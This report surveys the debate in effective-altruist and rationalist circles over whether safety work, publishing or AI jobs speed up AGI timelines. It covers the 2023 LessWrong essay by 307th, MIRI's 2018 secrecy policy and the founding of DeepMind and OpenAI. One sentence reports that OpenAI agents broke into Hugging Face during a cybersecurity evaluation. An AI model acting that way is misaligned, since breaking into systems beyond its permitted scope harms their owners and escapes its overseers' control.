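# Paralysis from overcaution in AI-risk communities: when worry about speeding up AI stops people from doing useful work

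## Why people who fear AI also fear speeding it up

Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence believe that a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Many of them come from two overlapping movements, effective altruism, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers, and the rationality community, which grew up around the web forum LessWrong. They tend to believe that humanity's chances of avoiding such a catastrophe depend on learning how to make these systems safe before anyone builds one, so they also worry about speeding up AI development. A safety paper may contain a method that makes AI systems more capable in general, and a job at an AI company may help that company move faster. A person who fears AI can therefore come to fear their own contribution to it, and a 2023 essay complained that this second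 fear was paralysing the community.

Much of the argument is about "timelines", or estimates of how long it will take AI to reach some very high level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Shortening timelines means getting there sooner. This report is mostly about individuals who avoid AI work, publication or publicity for fear of shortening timelines, even though no agreement binds anyone else to do the same, rather than about governments or companies that might agree to slow down together.

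### Two kinds of research that overlap

The worry is hard to act on because a single experiment often advances both capabilities and safety. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, while alignment research, or safety research, tries to make them pursue what their developers or users intend. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives examples of capabilities work that improves safety and of safety work that improves capabilities. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data before it is adapted to a task, makes models more accurate, but also more robust and easier to monitor. Work on truthfulness, which sounds like a pure safety goal, can make models more capable, because one way to reduce a model's false statements is to give it more knowledge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model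 on people's judgements of its answers, can also make models more capable, because people prefer answers from a smarter model.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for safety work's unintended contribution to AI's general abilities. In their example, a researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure alone, or make the whole model more capable, which raises the safety score too. The second approach may not make anyone safer, since a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but also do more damage. They advise measuring both safety and general capabilities, and they try this on anomaly detection, which means getting a model to notice inputs unlike those it has learned from. Image classifiers get better at this as they get more accurate, but some methods improve detection with hardly any gain in accuracy. The overlap between safety and capabilities is therefore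 a matter of degree, at least where there are scores to compare, but there are no such scores for a job offer or a half-formed theoretical idea.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers did so much to advance capabilities at the leading companies that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research "lost most of its meaning".

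### The argument from lost time

The basic case for caution is that safety research takes time, and faster AI progress leaves less time for it before AI becomes dangerous. Anything that speeds up progress therefore does some harm, even if it does good in other ways. The AI safety company Conjecture (2023) argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent, speeding up public progress towards AGI is "obviously bad", and only an overwhelming argument could justify doing it on purpose.

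How much harm an action does by speeding up AI depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another team would have published the same method three months later, the first team has brought it forward by only three months. Conjecture distrusts this excuse because few people worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, so an idea that looked obvious to an insider could go unused for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique years before it spread. Small accelerations also add up if every safety researcher excuses their own by saying someone else would have caused it.

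Conjecture also argued that early pushes compound, so that a small advance now could bring disaster much closer later. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind answered with a simple model. Suppose capability C grows in proportion to itself:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀e^(kt)

If capability C grows exponentially at rate k, a piece of work that immediately multiplies C by 1 + ε brings every later threshold forward by ln(1 + ε)/k, the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. The shift is the same whether the threshold is two years away or twenty. If capability doubles every year, a 1 percent gain brings each threshold forward by about five days.

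The commenter is right about this model, but it may mislead by holding the growth rate k fixed. Work that draws new money and people into the field changes the rate of growth as well as the level, and then the lost time does keep growing. A popular product could affect the growth rate far more than the technique inside it.

Few people in this debate want to slow all technology. Most start from differential technological development, a strategy the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means trying to slow dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because some people would evade a ban, but he argued that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. For example,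 defences against nanotechnology weapons should be in place before many powers can get the weapons. By this standard, a safety project that speeds AI up a little can still be worth doing if it speeds safety up more.

The same passage counts superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to hasten. Bostrom wrote that "getting superintelligence early is desirable" because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and superintelligence could help with other threats in the meantime. Differential development therefore gives people a reason to fear short timelines only if they also believe that safety research is behind and needs the extra years, as most of the people discussed here do.

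### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

The worry is less abstract because, by many accounts, people alarmed about AI have sped it up, and did so very early on.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to Ngo, Legg had been an early member of LessWrong and had given talks warning about the risks of AGI. When the founders needed money, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a gathering for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who had done most to spread the idea that such AI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky introduced the pair to the investor Peter Thiel. Millicosm's *Book Review* takes this account from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) lists Thiel's fund among the early investors,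 along with Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn fears that the race to build AGI may end in extinction, and a critic writing in Salon (2024) accused him of helping to start and fuel that race with his own money.

The evidence is thinner for OpenAI. Much of it comes from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reprinted the message, treated it as a retort in a quarrel between the two men. Alton's *Spectator* article, *The end is nigh*, also gives Yudkowsky a part in OpenAI's founding, but it too relies on Altman. The tweet is decent evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas reached the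 founders, but poor evidence of how much difference they made.

Some of the harshest judgements come from inside the community. Oliver Habryka, who helped run a shared office in Berkeley for people working on these problems, told its members in January 2023 that the community and its ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reprints his messages. He suspected that the effect on timelines was large and would have felt better about a world without any of the three companies, though he called himself quite uncertain. He thought that knowing about the risk had mostly made people keener to race. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on Astral Codex Ten, that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race against DeepMind.

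Some people who accept this history do not regret it. In *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka's passage, said he would give it "a different valence", and congratulated the movements on their remarkable influence.

A more serious doubt is whether the AI race would have happened anyway. Hassabis might have found another investor, and once AI began to work, other firms with money and computers would have had strong reasons to pursue it. Karen Hao disagrees. She argues in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backing and Altman's talent for raising money, could have set off the race to build ever larger models. Ngo, who blames safety researchers for a great deal, thinks Hao neglects Moore's law, the long and steady growth in computing power, and that somebody would have built large language models eventually.

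That turns the dispute into one about how much the community's help sped things up. It seems fair to say that people worried about AI helped both companies get started and probably brought the race forward, but nobody has a good way to measure by how much, and whether it was months or many years is close to guesswork. The movement that helped DeepMind find Thiel also built up much of the early field of AI safety, so anyone who blames it for the companies should also credit it with the research and the public warnings. Introducing Hassabis to Thiel was also a different kind of act from publishing a paper, and very few people who now worry about publishing are in a position to make a similar introduction.

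### Economic growth as a danger

The argument from lost time has no natural limit, because almost anything that makes a society richer or smarter also helps it build AI. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, applied the argument to the whole economy. FAI stands for "Friendly AI", his name at the time for AI that is safe and shares human values.

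Yudkowsky grew up believing that economic growth was one of the best things there is, and he still believed it for any future without dangerous AI. But he saw the future as a race between friendly and unfriendly AI. He expected extra researchers and computers to help unfriendly AI more, because safety depended more on insights that had to come one after another. He therefore thought growth would shorten the race and favor unfriendly AI. He preferred a world where unfriendly AI would arrive by default in 2055 to one where it would arrive in 2035.

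He also had some ideas for raising a country's growth rate, such as a network of all-electric robotic cars, and had thought of collecting them under the title "The Nice Things We Can't Have". He thought writing about them was very unlikely to make anything happen, but still admitted in the post to "a certain inhibition against trying things that would make everyone worse off". He was asking whether a good person should seize or avoid chances to help growth. He added later that he was not proposing to slow the economy down, which would achieve little and carry its own risks.

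In the comments, the cryptographer Wei Dai illustrated the worry with invented numbers. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world now does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow at 5 percent a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, 100 units of friendly AI work are done by then, but growth removes about 65 years in which something might have changed the ratio between the two kinds of work. Yudkowsky thought the most likely source of such a change was the rationalist and effective altruist movement, which was growing faster than the economy. Another commenter pointed out that a richer world might make that movement grow faster too.

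Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, thought the case improbable. He said it depended on five separate claims, gave each at most even odds, and put the chance that all five were true below 1 percent. He also argued that growth improves education and decision-making, and that a world that develops faster will fight fewer wars before it reaches any given technology, because faster growth does not make wars proportionally more frequent. Yudkowsky replied that a critic can make any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions. When another reader asked, though, he said the disagreement had made him doubt his original conclusion.

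His reluctance to publish is a useful test case because the stakes were low. By his own account, the posts he held back would have served mainly as entertainment. Their small chance of success shrinks the possible good and the possible harm in the same proportion, so the decision still depends on whether growth helps or hurts on balance, and he had become unsure about that.

### Caution and paralysis

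Sensibly cautious people weigh how much a piece of work would speed AI up against the good it would do. Paralysis here means avoiding work whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. It sets in when people reject any project that would speed AI up at all. The commenter who used algebra to answer Conjecture granted that less time for alignment is a real harm, but found it "extremely weird" to reject an action for having any bad effect, however many good ones it had.

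Wei Dai's figures show how fear of AI and fear of speeding it up can lead to different decisions. Suppose a safety project adds three and a half days' worth of normal progress to safety research and accidentally contributes the same amount of work to capabilities. Capabilities research is ten times the size, so AI arrives only about nine hours sooner. Refusing the project to avoid those nine hours would be a bad trade. But the calculation works only for ordinary projects. It leaves out the rare result that opens a new line of research or attracts many investors, and it ignores the time that governments need as well as researchers.

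Nobody knows these quantities well, so people can easily believe what suits them. Ngo complains that ambitious researchers can always imagine a future in which the work they already wanted to do is harmless. Similarly, an anxious researcher can always imagine one in which a modest paper is the step that causes a catastrophe.

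## The 2023 essay that said the community was becoming paralysed

On 20 October 2023, the LessWrong user 307th posted *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*. The title mocks an excuse that 307th thought AI safety people had begun to make for doing nothing. 307th wrote that they now cared more about timelines than about risk and had become "afraid of doing anything related to AI", including publishing alignment research. 307th argued that they were making their own work worse and cutting themselves off from the rest of the field in return for a minor slowdown in AI progress.

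### Whom a slowdown affects

307th objected to some ways of slowing AI down but not others, and sorted them by whom they affect. Government enforcement, which could range from one country's regulations to an international ban on models above a certain size, binds everybody, or at least a large group that includes many people who see no danger in AI. Voluntary coordination, such as an agreement among OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to pause capabilities work, would include only companies that already worry about AI. Individual withdrawal, such as deciding to stay out of AI or hold back a paper, binds only the person who does it.

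307th criticised only individual withdrawal, mostly because it removes careful developers and leaves the work to the rest, whereas a ban slows both groups. Individual withdrawals also cannot stop AI development while most of the field does not share the worry. 307th did not criticise voluntary coordination, although it has some of the same weakness, since companies that refuse to join can catch up.

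The people 307th criticised would accept much of this. One of them was Nate Soares, who had just handed over the running of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky later wrote that if OpenAI shut down, another company or nation would destroy the world instead. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, Soares called on the United States, China and other countries to stop superintelligence together, which would mean government enforcement on an international scale. He and 307th disagree about what a worried person should do in the meantime.

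### Three kinds of withdrawal

The most widely accepted kind is withdrawal from capabilities research. 307th easily found people who urged it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had warned in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) that people who go into AI to help usually end up "working primarily on capabilities, and making the situation worse". In a short post in May 2023, Soares had called pushing the frontier of capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked people to stop.

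Soares addressed his request to people who advance capabilities "directly and purposefully for its own sake", and exempted those who do it as a regretted side effect of alignment research. 307th quoted the exemption but did not discuss it. In the comments under his post, Soares repeated that he was not asking people to avoid every action that might advance capabilities, though he thought some alignment researchers made trade-offs he would not make himself. As an alternative, he suggested studying how modern AI systems work, ideally in a network of people who promised not to use their insights to push the frontier. One reader complained that, because of the exemption, nobody who came across the post would think it was about them.

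Alignment withdrawal means avoiding certain safety research, or keeping it private, in case it helps advance AI capabilities. The clearest example is MIRI, which stopped publishing most of its results in 2018. 307th's other evidence was about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares encouraged researchers to keep their work private insofar as it could significantly advance capabilities. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), Justin Shovelain and Elliot McKernon of the research group Convergence Analysis suggested choosing safer topics as one way to be sure of doing good.

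Both posts are milder than 307th's quotations make them seem. Soares guessed the field was not yet close to any such insight. He wanted the field to grow and admitted that secrecy would hinder that. He also thought that anyone who wanted less AI research in the open should start with ordinary capabilities work. Shovelain and McKernon considered some interpretability work fairly safe, such as explaining a model to humans rather than to another AI. They also saw a downside to leaving the field to commercial researchers, who might be less careful.

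The evidence is weakest for general withdrawal, meaning avoiding anything connected with AI. A reader had asked Mowshowitz how bad various activities were, from working at a big AI company to chatting about cool AI models. Mowshowitz called capabilities work, and directly funding it, "maximally bad". He was less worried about building applications, and thought it hard for most people to do much harm by spreading hype. 307th's quotation ends before the next paragraph, where Mowshowitz called tinkering with AI systems and trying to break them "generally a good thing", and told readers who wanted some AI art to "go for it". 307th nevertheless listed AI art communities among the places people were leaving out of worry.

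307th also claimed that Mowshowitz advised against investing in organisations that use AI. Mowshowitz was worried about AI companies that might run short of money, and he exempted Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft because they had more cash than they could need. He spent most of his article warning readers against overreacting, and told them to save for retirement, have children and live a normal life. As evidence that Soares opposed publicity, 307th cited *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* (2023), in which Soares congratulates DeepMind for not doing more to publicise AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft II. Whether a company should advertise its capabilities has little to do with whether a private person should talk about AI.

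307th was therefore fair about the calls to withdraw from capabilities work, exaggerated the case people had made for withdrawing from alignment work, and gave very little evidence of support for general withdrawal. Nearly all the evidence is of people advising withdrawal rather than withdrawing. MIRI is the only real example of the latter, and the student who gives up on a PhD because of something Mowshowitz wrote appears to be imaginary.

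Still, readers can take careful advice further than the adviser meant. In a comment on Soares's request, a job hunter who was struggling to find safety work asked whether it ruled out building web interfaces at OpenAI, working at a hedge fund that invests in AI, or even taking a job at Google unrelated to AI. "Or am I taking it too far", the job hunter wondered. Someone replied that applications of existing AI were fine, but web interfaces for a company at the frontier were not. 307th's complaint fits readers like this one better than it fits Soares or Mowshowitz.

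### Fewer worried people at AI companies

According to 307th, much of the harm would come from changing who works at the leading companies. 307th thought people who take the risk very seriously would probably build the first AGI and do it "with utmost caution". If they all left, somebody else would build it. Companies with worried leaders also hire alignment researchers, and there were already more qualified applicants than jobs.

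Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote the longest reply. He restated the essay's arguments "without the sass" and accepted many of them. He agreed that if worried people stay away, the companies will still exist and a smaller share of their staff will care about the risk, though the companies would presumably also move a little more slowly. He was less convinced by the forecast of utmost caution. He pointed out that the companies could be much more or much less careful than they were, and that experts disagreed about whether even great care would be enough.

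Later events count against the forecast. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that the leading companies were all "massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety. This evidence does not refute 307th, because companies run by people with no fear of AI might have been worse.

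Some people think the safety jobs do harm. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* gives several reasons, including that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products, and that research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. If this is right, losing those jobs would be a benefit. A commenter on 307th's essay compared taking such a job to joining Shell to push for renewable energy. Oil companies gain public acceptance by funding carbon capture, and AI companies could use well-funded safety departments in the same way. The commenter knew of no strong evidence on whether people can change a company from within.

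307th wrote about worried people as a group, but a founder or head of research can change how careful a company is, while one engineer among thousands usually cannot. Byrnes suggested that someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should keep asking what they are actually working on, and whether they are making the arguments they came to make or their colleagues are changing their mind in ways they would not endorse. They can leave if they don't like the answers.

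### Weaker research

307th also expected the research to get worse. Researchers outside the companies have less computing power and less practical knowledge, and they cannot study the newest systems. The people who build those systems are unlikely to read their papers. If fear of leaks stops researchers from talking freely to each other, the research suffers further. Nobody can work out how to build a safe general intelligence without learning something about how to build one, so a researcher who avoids anything useful for capabilities may rule out every promising line of research.

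A commenter answered that the best alignment work is theoretical and does not need big models. Byrnes also doubted that big models were necessary. The commenter thought caution was safer either way. If the theorists are wrong and people follow their advice, experimental safety work slows down, but capabilities research slows down even more. If they are right and people ignore them, the field speeds up AI for the sake of less useful work. This argument assumes that the people who take the advice do enough of the world's capabilities research that it would slow noticeably if they stopped.

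Soares has used a toy model to explain why time matters so much to the theorists. In it, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Large teams can divide up 900 of them, but the other 100 belong to four projects that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if all 900 divisible person-years get done in exchange, because the four projects would not be finished in time.

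307th doubted that long theoretical projects of this kind could work. 307th argued that a theory of how advanced minds think would accumulate mistakes without experiments to correct it, and that those experiments would involve a lot of capabilities research. The value of extra time depends on who is right. Under Soares's model, two more years can matter more than hundreds of researchers, but someone who agrees with 307th will think that a theorist who avoids capabilities research is wasting that time.

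Another commenter, an engineer, pointed out that once alignment is solved, somebody still has to get every leading company to use the solution and make sure that nobody else builds an equally powerful system without it. The engineer doubted that a small group in Berkeley or London "carefully not talking to anyone else" could even solve alignment, and was very certain it could not do the rest. The point about adoption applies to theoretical work too, although a theorist could in principle keep quiet for years and share the answer at the end.

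### Credibility with governments

307th thought withdrawal would make a government pause less likely as well. To outsiders, "capabilities research" is just AI research. If everyone who worries about AI leaves the field, ministers who consult the experts will hear that there is nothing to worry about. 307th pointed to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and asked why its organisers had not put Yudkowsky's name at the top. They listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first, two pioneers of modern AI, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

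The same list can support the opposite conclusion, since its first two names are people known for academic research. One commenter argued that credibility comes mainly from knowledgeable people outside the leading companies. In the commenter's view, a field looks untrustworthy when nearly all its members depend on AGI developers for their pay, and Bengio and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, gain "a huge amount of credibility" from being independent.

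307th replied that Russell and Bengio had earned their standing by publishing AI research, which the community now discouraged even more than working at a secretive company. 307th argued that future AI professors would therefore tend to be people who did not care about the risk. The commenter called this a straw man and knew of nobody who had argued against the kind of research or writing that won the two men over. Russell had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Bengio had students doing safety work with little effect on capabilities. The commenter thought that speaking plainly about the harm done by frontier AI had helped to attract Russell in particular.

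The straw man charge is only partly fair, because 307th and the commenter were talking about different things. Safety writing persuaded Russell and Bengio, but governments listen to them because of their earlier work. By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed mostly about speed. The commenter thought changing who becomes a professor would take decades, which was probably too long given the pace of AI. 307th thought it could matter sooner, since OpenAI was founded in 2015 and raised the profile of AI risk in 2022.

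Later evidence is mixed. Looking back on 2023, MIRI's new chief executive wrote that developments like the release of ChatGPT seemed to have made people, including policymakers, much more willing to discuss extinction. That supports 307th's view, but much of the change came from the product itself, which also intensified the race. In 2026 employees of the leading companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to control the pace of frontier AI, which they could not have done if they had stayed out of the industry. Mowshowitz noted that the best-known employees were especially likely to have signed. On the other hand, the title of *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety and that's poisoning the well* is a complaint about company leaders as messengers. A commenter argued there that the public rejects warnings of extinction because it mostly hears them from chief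 executives who conspicuously fail to say "shut it down".

The credibility argument seems strongest for people who could become respected academics, since they would have both expertise and independence. It gives an ordinary engineer much less reason to take a job at an AI company.

### What the delay is worth

307th never estimated how much AI progress would slow if worried people left capabilities research. As an invented example, suppose they do a tenth of that research and all quit at once. If nobody replaces them, ten years of progress takes a little over eleven. If employers make up half the lost work, the delay is about six months.

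The delay could be longer if the people who left were exceptional. Shovelain and McKernon quoted an anonymous expert who said that AI is a small field in which top researchers and engineers "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress". But one of 307th's commenters thought that safety researchers' net contribution to capabilities "effectively rounds to zero", in which case their absence would cause hardly any delay. Ngo's account suggests that alignment researchers advanced capabilities more than that.

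307th saw no need to settle this, because the trade looked bad on almost any view of the benefits. 307th told Byrnes that most people would have more impact if they dropped the thought "I'm worried this will advance timelines" entirely and asked only how to reduce the risk. Byrnes found this confused, because if a shorter timeline makes a good outcome less likely, it is part of the risk. He accepted that a tiny acceleration can be worth a large benefit, but some actions shorten timelines massively for a tiny benefit, and people can't tell the two apart if they have already decided to ignore effects on timelines.

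Byrnes wanted people to weigh each decision separately. He said he did this with his own publications, but found it stressful and never knew whether he had chosen correctly. Another commenter agreed with him and added that people early in their careers probably need to worry less. Byrnes was right that 307th's rule goes too far, but his own method is hard to use with little information, and an anxious person who has to judge every case may still end up doing nothing.

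Byrnes also objected to 307th's claim that people who make terrible accusations against AI companies admit, when pressed, that the companies may be reducing the risk. He replied that lots of people are very confident, even when pressed, that the world would be much better off if the big AI companies, especially OpenAI, had never existed. 307th had seen critics make the admission several times, but conceded that others were extremely confident.

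307th guessed that without those companies, Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia would have led the field, and their leaders would have assured the public that the danger was science fiction. Nobody can check either version of history, and the answer matters less than it seems for anyone choosing a job now. A person can wish that OpenAI had never existed and still want it to employ people who worry about AI, or be glad it exists and think it already has enough engineers.

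## A research institute that stopped publishing: MIRI from 2018

MIRI, the small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded, spent years publishing mathematical work on how to make advanced AI safe. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results private, partly because they might help others build more capable AI. MIRI is a useful case because its leaders explained their reasons at length and several of its researchers have since described what the secrecy was like.

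MIRI's leaders believed that people were still too confused about intelligence to make AI safe. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called MIRI's work "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity, which he could think about clearly at twenty but not at ten, because he had since learned the better concepts that mathematicians had worked out. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas like "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI at a goal. One of its best-known results, logical induction, is a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Soares said that practising AI researchers had no use for it, and that MIRI had never intended it for them.

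MIRI started exploring new research directions alongside this theory in 2017, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand and control from the start. Gradient descent, the method behind modern AI, improves a system through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. The work involved writing software to test ideas, so MIRI could now use good engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician. The new secrecy mostly concerned this programme.

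### The rule and its reasons

Soares called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Researchers elsewhere normally publish unless they have a reason not to.

MIRI did not plan to keep everything secret forever, since its findings could only help if they reached the people building AI. It could publish a result, share it with other safety groups that kept their work private, or show it to a group it trusted to be careful. Soares expected MIRI to judge these questions better later, though some delays might be very long. He admitted that waiting gave others less time to build on a result and made it more likely that someone would waste effort rediscovering it.

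He thought it was very hard to tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas were dangerous, and offered two comparisons. Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so that the user knows how big the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if a theory of alignment turned out like that, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Nobody can recognise a cat in a photograph with probability theory alone, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's theory was more like probability theory, publishing it could help people build dangerous AI many years later.

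The danger also depended on timelines. If deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, was already close to AGI, MIRI's theory would have little time to influence capabilities research. MIRI's secrecy therefore mattered most if AGI was far off, even though the general argument for caution is that time is short. Many people at MIRI thought it at least plausible that AGI was close, but they disagreed with each other, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

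Fear of speeding up AI was also getting in the way of research. Soares wrote that many researchers, himself included, would "flinch away from having insights" if they had not yet thought through how those insights might affect capabilities. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long approval process, and researchers reported that they could think more freely there. Under the new policy, they could have an idea, discuss it with colleagues, and worry about its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it. Soares therefore saw secrecy partly as a way to reduce this paralysis. His evidence was researchers' reports about their own thinking, and the retreats may also have helped by removing other distractions.

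Soares's other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. People who had read its papers often misunderstood why it had written them, so he doubted that they would miss much without new ones. He compared MIRI's current work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electrical and magnetic effects but could not express what he knew in mathematics, as James Clerk Maxwell later did in a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, and Soares thought most AI researchers could likewise wait for MIRI's finished ideas.

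This is a good argument for not spending months on polished papers, but a weaker one for secrecy. By Soares's own account, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had shown it only to his colleagues, Maxwell could have read it only if he had been one of them. MIRI could also have posted rough notes and declined to explain them, which would have taken very little time.

Soares acknowledged that the policy had substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess researchers, to get ideas and criticism from outside, and to raise money, because donors could not see what they were paying for. It would also do less to help other researchers, and keeping secrets would cause social and practical trouble. Soares said MIRI would try to make up for the harm to recruitment. He was not much worried about helping other researchers less, and he expected MIRI to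 bear the remaining drawbacks in full. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

### Whether to talk about timelines

The secrecy began before the announcement. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described its early stages in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected group that ran workshops on clear thinking.) In early 2017, MIRI's leaders were coming to believe that AGI was near. Many researchers moved to secret projects, and Taylor learned almost nothing about them. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that someone had a secret project. Instead, they were to tell an executive, who could introduce them to people with similar projects.

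One critic in the comments argued that this rule protected hardly anything. It hid only who was working on a secret project, and knowing that would not help anyone build AI. The critic added that people could have just said they had a project they couldn't discuss. Another commenter had the impression that many researchers liked keeping quiet because it was easier than remembering exactly what they were allowed to say. A further defence was that once an organisation knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start teaching people to keep secrets.

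Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists would bring AI sooner. She also faced considerable pressure to accept that AGI was coming soon and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. She later published forecasting work similar to the post she had planned and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was.

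A reader asked whether anyone would defend this fear, and some people did. One thought that discussion of short timelines had influenced research on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as they get bigger, and that this research had encouraged OpenAI to build much larger models. The commenter considered the effect real but not huge, and guessed that open discussion was still worth it. Others have kept quiet for a similar reason. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

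The most useful reply separated a forecast from the reasons for it. A company learns very little from hearing that AGI may come within ten years, but it might learn what to try if it also hears that the reason is a particular neglected method. A person with reasons like that might avoid the whole subject to avoid having to explain them, which would account for some of the silence around MIRI. But someone else pointed out that explaining the reasons is only dangerous if the person knows the route to AGI, and few people can have known it.

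Taylor's post seems a poor candidate for this sort of caution. She doubted that AGI was near, so her forecast was unlikely to tempt anyone to rush. The more likely danger was that colleagues who disagreed would respond by explaining why they expected AGI soon. But people who cannot hear the reasons for a forecast have to trust the forecaster, and many people in the community were choosing careers based on short timelines.

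Taylor's account is mostly about the psychological harm she believed the culture around MIRI and CFAR had caused. She had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and believed during it that she had destroyed parts of the world. She asked whether that was surprising when people had encouraged her for more than a year to think that a blog post could do the same. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that she had left out important context. He attributed her illness and several others mainly to a different social circle and its use of psychedelic drugs, though he said he lacked hard evidence for all of this. Taylor answered him in *Occupational Infohazards*, noting that readers had voted his comment far above her post and seemed to think it discredited her.

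Soares wrote that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that she had misunderstood or misconstrued some of the conversations. His examples were a plan he had once described for using AI and some of Yudkowsky's tweets, neither of which concerned secrecy. Another person, who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI, reported a very different experience but did not think this made Taylor's account false. Nobody can determine the cause of her illness from a comment thread, but her account of the secrecy does not depend on the cause, and other people have described similar rules.

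### "Overly cautious with infosec"

Critics of the policy often repeat a phrase from Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023. In a published conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he said "I think we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). He was on a small team that Soares loosely mentored, talking with them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. The team hoped to learn how Soares thought about minds and goals, and perhaps to find something important by thinking the same way.

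Kwa said the team kept its work secret out of worry that Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking, which was seen as good for both alignment and capabilities research, would spread. If the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, those researchers would pick up this way of thinking and pass it on to people at OpenAI, who would use it to make AI more capable. Kwa thought the team did not have enough evidence to believe this and should have shared more.

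The chain could fail at any of four steps. MIRI's way of thinking may not help with capabilities, it may be hard to pick up from conversation, the people who pick it up may not carry it to OpenAI, and OpenAI may have no use for it. If each step had even odds, the whole chain would have a one in sixteen chance of holding, but those odds are invented, and almost any event looks unlikely when split into enough conditions. It is easy to believe that alignment researchers could have carried the ideas to OpenAI, because people did move between the two. There is much less evidence that the ideas would have helped once they got there. Kwa's team spent a year trying to absorb MIRI's way of thinking and produced no impressive research.

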